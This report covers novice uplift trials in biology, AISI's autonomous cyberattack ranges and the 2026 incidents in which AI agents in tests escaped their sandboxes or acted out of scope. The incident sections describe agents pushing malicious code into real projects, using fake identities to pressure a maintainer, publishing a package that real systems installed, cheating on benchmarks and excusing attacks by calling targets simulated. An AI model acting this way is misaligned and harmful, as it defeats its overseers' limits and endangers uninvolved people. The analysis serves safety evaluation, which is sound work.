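OpenAI's researchers knew how to get useful answers about biology from gpt-oss. A novice with the same weights might ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or not notice that it was wrong. Uplift trials measure how much this matters by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't.

### What a person adds or loses

A model's knowledge helps in a laboratory only if the user asks a useful question, understands the reply, catches its mistakes and carries out the advice. In a model-only test, the evaluator writes the questions and scores only the answers, so the test can overestimate how much the model would help a novice. It can also underestimate that help, because a person can compare several models or go back with new details after a failed experiment.

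Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If U is 5, people succeed five times as often with the model as without it. U doesn't show the starting level, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, one participant's lucky success could make U infinite.

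They also recommend testing the model on its own. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person may simply have passed on its answer. If it does better alone, the participants are not using its full ability, and an attacker who used it more skilfully could achieve more than they did.

### What the two groups must share

For the comparison to be valid, the groups must differ only in their access to the model. Researchers assign people at random so that the groups have similar knowledge, and both groups need the same tasks, time, materials and incentives. The control group also needs the ordinary tools an attacker would have, especially web search. Otherwise, the model's measured effect includes the benefit of information that anyone could have looked up. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and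 inconsistent methods.

A trial with an internet-only control group measures how much language models add in total. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may instead want to know how much it adds to the models people can already download, which would require giving the control group those older models. The trials below all use internet-only controls, so they can't measure that difference.

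### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many had more background in biology than in laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

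The five tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

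Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Across all participants, no single task showed a significant difference, although the model group had the higher success rate on four of the five. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, those rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

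### Why nine completions settle so little

The core tasks turned out to be much harder than predicted. When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively.

Because there were so few completions, the 95% confidence interval for U runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64% of the time.

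The result rules out very large effects on this outcome under these conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which is well outside the interval. Detecting a doubling would require a much bigger trial. A standard calculation gives roughly 440 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate.

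Active Site's researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data are compatible with slight harm. In the same analysis, the estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, so it would be a mistake to cube the single-task figure to predict success on three tasks in a row.

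People with models also got further before failing. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. With more time, some might have finished, or they might have remained stuck on manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

Participants' experience with the models may explain why the benefit was small. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but arrived at the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten people with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though this may be because people who were struggling asked more questions.

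### What the participants had and lacked

The trial's conditions match a lone novice's in some respects and differ widely in others:

| Affordance | In the Active Site trial | A lone novice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Laboratory safety, and four hours on using language models | Whatever they teach themselves |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks, with no study at home | Possibly many months |
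| Equipment and materials | A fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock | Must find, buy and set up everything |
| Safeguards | Safety filters off | On for hosted models, absent from some open-weight ones |
| Software | General models from three companies and public databases; other AI tools blocked | Any agent or design software they can install and run |
| Colleagues | None; messaging and posting online blocked | Online forums, perhaps an accomplice |
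| Motivation | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Strong in some cases |

The filters were off, but the models may still have had their training to refuse. Active Site's researchers caution against treating their result as a worst case, partly because an attacker could connect a model to specialised software or to tools that automate laboratory work.

### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked entirely on a computer. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one coding task each, either with or without models.

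Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is actually the ratio of the odds. The largest gap was in designing DNA fragments, where novices scored 0.78 with models and 0.17 without. Agents working alone did about as well or better on what appears to be the same task in ABC-Bench, so the novices may have contributed little.

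On other tasks, novices using models did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 0.25 and the models 0.49. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the novices scored 0.42 and the models 0.61. The novices clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.28 against 0.21. However, some participants had found that exam's questions online, so copied answers may explain part of their lead.

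These losses could give false reassurance about an attacker who uses models better. But trusting the model more would not always help, and it would not have corrected the wrong sequences in Active Site's laboratory. The novices were also poor judges of their own answers, and those who used models and said they were completely certain scored only about 0.45 on average. An error that has little consequence on a test could waste weeks in a laboratory.

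The models did not improve scores on one task, a virology problem. Both groups received a published paper describing the required method, and the group with models scored 0.53 while the group without scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, and so replaced much of the help the models would have given. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

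They also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that safeguards do little to reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because some tasks covered ordinary biology, which a model has little reason to refuse, and participants' silence about refusals is a poor measure of how many occurred.

The results of the two trials are reasonably consistent. Models helped a lot when people only had to produce a correct answer, and perhaps a little when they had to act on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, adds that the gain may depend on what users already know. Neither trial tested experts in neighbouring fields, who might use a model to bridge a gap between disciplines.

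### Smaller trials, planning and hacking

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how the choice of task can limit a trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time.

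An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so the result is weak evidence of how novices would perform alone. An earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and users of o1 complained that its long replies slowed them down.

| Trial | Participants | Main models | Time | Help provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 laboratory novices | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 | 156 hours | Laboratory and materials, no advice |
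| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 13 hours per task | A key paper for one task |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | ChatGPT o1 | About three days per attempt | Laboratory, materials and an expert |

Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy to reveal much uplift and recommend one that almost nobody can complete without a model. Active Site used a task that hard, but almost nobody completed it with a model either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also think researchers should focus on recording how models help instead of pursuing statistical significance, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues want larger trials. Detailed records help show where advice fails, but a developer who wants to claim that a model adds little still needs enough participants to rule out a dangerous effect.

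Developers have mostly studied planning. In trials run by Anthropic, novices planned how to acquire biological weapons with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

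Evidence from people using models in cybersecurity is less direct. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes automated hacking tests combined with studies in which experts worked with the model. Experts' results can show what a skilled operator might gain from it, but they are a poor guide to what a novice would gain. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people became better at detecting network intrusions when they worked with a language model. Recognising an attack and carrying one out require some of the same knowledge, but an attacker also has to find a way in and avoid being noticed.

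### How a trial can err in both directions

A well-stocked laboratory makes success more likely in both groups. Outside the trial, a novice would have to find a workspace, obtain materials and combine the separate tasks into one process. Active Site's researchers therefore warn against concluding that their participants could complete the whole process on their own.

The effect on uplift is harder to predict. If models are good at helping people choose equipment and find suppliers, a trial that skips those stages understates the models' value. But if nearly everyone fails to obtain the materials, help with the later stages makes little practical difference.

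Short schedules usually reduce participants' success. Zhang, who devised the attacker profiles with six attributes, points out that participants may spend the start of a trial getting used to their surroundings. A trial can end before they are working at full speed. In the Active Site trial, people who could not measure liquids accurately enough had to keep practising for up to ten days before starting the next tasks, and the last task became available only at the 23rd session. An attacker with six months would spend a much smaller share of that time on such preparation.

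Weak incentives can also make participants perform worse than a motivated attacker would. Most people doing the written tasks in the Scale AI trial were staff on hourly pay with no reward for correct answers. The researchers regard this as a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to persist with a hard problem. Active Site counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, though a committed attacker might not have given up. However, participants didn't have to hide what they were doing, which gave them an advantage over real attackers.

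### Results about older models

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants could use it for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The Los Alamos results appeared in December 2025 but concerned o1. Active Site's participants had used its successor, o3, that summer.

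Repeating a large trial for every new model would be impractical. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. This would be much cheaper, but it needs many comparable trials. The estimates could also be badly wrong for physical work, since high biology scores in 2025 did not lead to more completed workflows.

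Users change as well as models, and people who have spent years working with language models may ask better questions than those who received four hours of training in 2025. Control groups that resemble real people without AI will also become harder to find. Active Site blocked every language model it knew of, including the summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools for the study.

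## Tests on simulated company networks

In AISI's tests on simulated company networks, AI models work without a human attacker. In April 2026, the best model took over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had broken into a hardened network in every run they completed.

### Results on three ranges

The attack on The Last Ones, a small simulated company network with a deliberate weakness, takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools.

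The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the control technology used in power plants and factories. The model must first get through an ordinary computer network, where the first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

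Zero Energy, the newest range, has stronger security. The table lists results by the month AISI reported them. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the May results for Mythos Preview, and the GPT-5.5 result comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Reported | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
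| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
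| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave the newer version of Mythos Preview to its partners. The newer version completed The Last Ones six times, and the older one three times. That difference alone is weak evidence of progress, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which makes real progress more likely.

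### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the purpose is to test whether models can find and exploit an unintended attack path.

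The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate Windows domains (groups of machines and accounts managed together). Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. The models started on the Kali Linux machine without passwords for these domains. To succeed, a model had to recover the encoded password of the research domain's main administrator account.

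Help Net Security reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The model's median successful run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

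Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. But that range applies only to repeated attacks on Zero Energy. All twelve runs used the same machines with the same configuration mistakes, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against other companies.

Tests on more varied tasks found a smaller difference between models. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios that a model must carry out from start to finish, Irregular measured average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A moderate difference in ability can produce an all-or-nothing result on a single range if one model can barely complete the hardest step and the other can't.

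### How the test conditions affect the result

The table below compares Zero Energy with a real attack on a company. The directions in the middle column are partly AISI's own caveats and partly inferences from them.

| Condition at Zero Energy | Likely effect on the model's chances | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Raises them | Large for someone using the public model; none for someone with an equally good open-weight model |
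| No security team | Raises them | How quickly the target's staff notice an intruder and act |
| Credential Guard off | Raises them | Whether the target uses it, and whether the model could find another way |
| Unintended access to internal services | Raises them | Little for an attacker who already has a foothold |
| No internet access | Lowers them | How much the model needs new tools, documentation or reports of flaws |
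| No human operator | Lowers them | The operator's skill |
| Limited scaffold and budget | Lowers them | Whether the attacker has better ones |
| No prior knowledge of the network | Lowers them | How much the attacker has already learned |
| No real users or old systems | Lowers them | Whether the target has them |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Unknown | How quickly the target installs updates |
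| Small network without cloud services | Unknown | How many mistakes a larger network contains, and how hard they are to find |
| One narrow objective | Unknown | What the attacker wants |

For the last three conditions, whether the test is easier or harder than a real attack depends on the target or the attacker. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the software on Zero Energy was more than two months out of date, which made it easier to attack than a company that installs updates within days. A company that leaves its systems unpatched for a year would be easier still. The test's objective could also be easier or harder than a real attacker's. A spy who has the administrator's password still has to find the right files and copy them out, while an extortionist might do enough damage without ever controlling the research domain.

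The effect of a human operator is also uncertain. AISI thinks a person steering the model could improve the results, which is probably true if that person is a skilled hacker. But in the biology tasks by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models alone. An amateur might ruin a 15-hour run by interrupting it because it seemed to be making no progress.

AISI switched the internet off at Zero Energy a few months after dealing with an incident during tests on its ranges. An attacker with internet access could have looked up flaws published since September that the missing updates would have fixed, whereas the models had to discover any such flaw themselves.

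### Why the biases do not cancel

Four conditions favour the model and five work against it, but we can't assume that the errors roughly balance. Nobody has measured how large any of them is, and they don't affect the same quantity.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Internet access, an operator or a better scaffold might have made the runs faster and cheaper, but could not have raised the success rate. The favourable conditions may have raised it considerably. The result could therefore overstate, but not understate, how often real attacks with the model would succeed.

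AISI nevertheless describes its findings as a floor. This is reasonable as a claim about how difficult a network the model can handle, since with more help it might break into one better protected than Zero Energy. But the findings don't establish a minimum for how often attackers will succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the test can only have understated its ability. It failed even though there was no security team to stop it and the same router fault was presumably available, which is stronger evidence of a limit than failure on a fully defended network would be. The restrictions still leave some doubt, because a skilled operator or a better scaffold might have got it past the step where it failed.

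The biases also affect different stages of an attack. Mathur quotes AISI's list of what an attacker would still need to do, which includes getting initial access and avoiding or outpacing the defenders. If the attacker already has a usable copy of the model, the chance of success is roughly:

P(success) = P(gets in) × P(could take over, once inside) × P(finishes before anyone stops it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Zero Energy mainly measured the second, and found it close to 1 for both Astra models. Suppose a model gets into a particular company half the time, and defenders fail to stop it one time in five. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%. Improving the scaffold for the takeover stage would not change this figure, but faster defenders could bring it close to zero.

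These numbers are invented, and the stages are not fully separate. A good operator might improve all three by finding a way in, choosing a direct route and helping the model avoid detection. An operator could therefore matter far more on a defended network than on Zero Energy, where a model had no reason to avoid detection.

### Starting outside and inside the network

AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have a better isolated network. Models will start either outside it, to represent an attacker with only a connection to the company's public systems, or inside it, to represent one who has bought a stolen password or recruited an employee.

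Testing models from both inside and outside the network would separate the first two probabilities in the formula. If a model succeeded in 90% of runs from inside and 30% from outside, it would be getting in about one time in three, assuming the foothold it gained was as useful as the one AISI supplies. If the two rates were nearly equal, the outer defences would add little, and a company would have to rely on internal barriers and on detecting the intruder. If the model succeeded only from inside, the result would matter mainly for attackers who can get a foothold some other way.

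The comparison is fair only if the runs that start outside the network have enough tokens for the extra work, and if both starting positions are tested on the same version of the network. If GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on the new version than in November, AISI could not tell from that alone whether the starting position or the stronger isolation was responsible.

### The missing defenders

Neither starting position would show whether a security team could stop the model. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish the best models from one another. Zero Energy added automated protection, but nobody was there to act on its warnings. As expected, the two Astra models had the same success rate and differed only in time and cost.

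In March 2026, the NCSC described attacks by the models of the time as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That assessment predates all the results in the table above. In December, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, still expected such attacks to be detectable, but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time, as Diario TI reports.

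The lengths of the runs show roughly how quickly a company would have to respond. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra takes 15.4 hours, so one that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end at about 9.30 on Saturday morning. A median run by the older Astra would end early on Sunday afternoon. A company with staff on watch all weekend would have many hours to respond to an alert, while one that reads its alerts on Monday would be too late in both cases.

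According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Yet he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy and no capable security team.

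Some ranges from 2026 include defences that react. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. Some of the networks contain honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose an intruder, and run protective software on the real machines. The design also allows for a monitoring operator who responds to suspicious behaviour.

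The best of the six AI systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the attacker has a foothold and 16.1% of those that require exploiting a flaw in a web application. The agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs, but they altered some of their attacks to get past the protective software. This suggests that automated defences can detect a model more reliably than they can stop it.

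The 31.7% covers networks with and without defences, so it does not measure the effect of the defences. To isolate that effect, Liu and colleagues would have to run the same agents on the same network with the defences on and off. The step limit may also have held the agents back.

The study does offer evidence about another affordance the models lacked at Zero Energy, prior knowledge of the target. In the basic version of the foothold tasks, an agent gets only the address of the first machine. The second level adds a map of the network, and the third adds specific known flaws and hints. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate on these tasks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. An attacker with good intelligence about the target could benefit in a similar way, though not necessarily by the same amount.

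A cheaper alternative to testing against a live security team would be to record when the monitoring software first raises a serious alert in each run and when the model reaches its objective. The evaluator could then report what share of runs would have finished before the team responded, assuming response times of one hour, eight hours and two days. This would only be an estimate, because a model that loses nothing by setting off alerts may set off many more than one told to stay hidden, and a real intruder might change course after noticing a response.

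### A test on AISI's own cloud

AISI has also tried models on a copy of a system it uses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks attacking a staging copy of their research platform, a separate version for trying out changes. The copy held no real data, but its defences and detection systems exactly matched those of the live platform. The assumed attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

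The staff used models in three ways:

- A coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them.
- An autonomous agent attacked the staging copy from a researcher's account.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

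The autonomous agent and the human-led attack both found the same previously unknown configuration error, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole route for less than £150 in tokens.

This result supports the Zero Energy findings in two ways. First, the human operator wasn't essential for finding this error, although the methods that took more human work to set up gave clearer results overall. Second, the route relied on a mistake that nobody had planted, in a system run by security experts. Unnoticed configuration errors, like the faulty router at Zero Energy, are therefore a realistic weakness, and removing every one that AISI can find might make the next version less like an ordinary company.

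A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. Whether a network counts as "defended" may therefore depend on which product the company bought, and a test report that mentions only "monitoring" does not identify the product.

Unlike the agent in the exercise, an outside attacker would first need to obtain a researcher's account, and would not have the private source code or the engineers who could tell which reported flaws were real. The exercise measured what the monitoring detected, but not whether AISI's staff could have shut the agent out before it reached the data.

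## Internet access in tests and the incidents of 2026

The models at Zero Energy worked offline. Until the summer of 2026, AISI normally gave models internet access in its cyber tests, and in July some agents used that access to target real people.

### Why evaluators allowed access

AISI's *Incident Report* gives two reasons for the open internet connection. Capable human attackers have one, so a test without it would leave out something they can use. The agents also needed to download tools for the task, and evaluators can't easily predict which ones an agent will use.

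An internet connection differs from a debugger or a manual because a model can use it to gain further affordances. A connected model may find software, open accounts, publish code or ask a stranger for help. Sharkey and colleagues would count whatever the model can do with these further affordances among its reachable capabilities. The evaluator therefore can't list in advance everything the test supplies.

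Evaluators already knew that search could inflate scores by leading agents to published solutions. On 21 July, four days before a more serious problem began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet:

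| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent running on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. It also tried to persuade other people and their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

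The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that human caution, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often each model would take such actions. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. This also makes capability harder to measure, because if agents can leave things for each other online, a later run may start with affordances that the evaluator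 never supplied and the first run didn't have.

### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of scope. The misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online, because earlier experience had not shown that models trained to respect limits needed to be told. Finally, AISI relied on general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the tests as they ran.

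The institute also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The same access is much more dangerous once a model can keep up a deception for hours.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but not reliably. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in AISI's later experiments, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers had repeatedly told it that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The targets in these experiments were in fact simulated, which makes the results harder to interpret. But Mythos 5 also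 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Evaluators can't rely on this difference, because the models that most need testing are new ones whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers. In its follow-up to the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

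### Tests that were supposed to be offline

AISI opened its connection on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents in the same year in tests that they had meant to be isolated.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber test and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The test had no open internet connection, but it could fetch software packages from an online repository through a proxy server. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. OpenAI said the agents retrieved answers to the benchmark, according to The Indian Express.

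In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, no model had to break out of its test environment to reach the internet. The same outside partner built all the tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The earliest case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it.

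A configuration error like this also makes the test report wrong. The report would describe the test as offline, so readers would think the score shows what the model can do without the internet. SC Media argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected their test. Evaluators can tell them only if they keep a record of each run's settings.

### What AISI and others changed

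After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute announced that it had made the three changes it had set as conditions for resuming them:

- It controls internet access more tightly, and evaluators have to justify access for each test.
- It monitors evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block an action that goes out of scope.
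- It has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Its plans included checking that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work. Later in October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

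OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. The Australian government guidance *Securing AI testing environments* advises evaluators to give agents few permissions and only short-lived credentials, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

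### What could replace an open connection

An evaluator who closes the connection can give back some of what the model has lost. The four main substitutes preserve different abilities:

| Substitute | What the model can still do | What an attacker could do that the model can't | Remaining danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copies of software and documents | Use whatever the evaluator chose beforehand | Find something the evaluator did not foresee, or published after the copy; contact anyone | Small, unless the copies arrive through a live proxy |
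| List of approved addresses | Use up-to-date versions of selected sites | Use the rest of the web, including servers of their own | Approved sites may accept messages and uploads |
| Simulated websites | Register, publish and deceive within the simulation | Use real services and exploit real people's mistakes | Small, if the simulation is properly isolated |
| Human-approved requests | Reach any site that a reviewer allows | Work at full speed; do things that a responsible reviewer would refuse | A reviewer may approve a harmful request that looks harmless |

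Local copies work fairly well for tests of attacks on an internal network, because much of what the model needs from outside is software and documentation. An evaluator can fill gaps in the copies by recording which packages and pages the model tried to fetch, adding the harmless ones and running the test again.

Limiting the model to a list of approved addresses avoids stale copies, but the evaluator also has to restrict what the model does on each site. Most lists would include GitHub, where programmers share and review code, because it hosts so many security tools. Mythos 5 also tried to get its malicious code accepted there. The evaluator could allow downloads and block uploads, but then the model couldn't publish malicious code, as a real attacker might.

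Of the four, only simulated websites let a model attempt deception without a real victim. In September, AISI used simulations to test how often GPT-6 Astra would attempt an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The model did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such a test can show what a model attempts, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on how the evaluator wrote the simulated people. The test overstates what an attacker could do if they are more gullible than real maintainers, and understates it if they are more suspicious.

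Models may also notice that a website is simulated. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 package incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. This caveat matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do unprompted, but less for misuse, because an attacker wants the model to take the harmful actions and can tell it that everything is simulated.

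Having a human approve each request preserves the widest choice of websites but slows the model down. If an agent makes 200 requests in a run and a reviewer takes five minutes over each, the reviews add almost 17 hours, more than doubling the length of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run at Zero Energy. An attacker who runs 25 copies at once has no such delay. Reviewers would also have to refuse any request to deceive a real person, so this substitute can't measure a model's ability to deceive people either.

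### Safety as a limit on realism

Evaluators can overcome many restrictions with more money or time, but it would still be unacceptable to let a model deceive strangers or attack companies that have not agreed to take part. Criminals do not observe this limit. If a model fails a test because it could not contact anyone outside the network, the evaluator may conclude that it cannot carry out an attack, when an attacker using it with an ordinary internet connection could succeed. But if the evaluator allows internet access to find out, the model may cause outsiders the harm that the test was meant to help prevent.

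The conflict gets worse as models improve. Evaluators now have to restrict the strongest models most, so the tests that matter most for safety decisions may be the least realistic in this respect.

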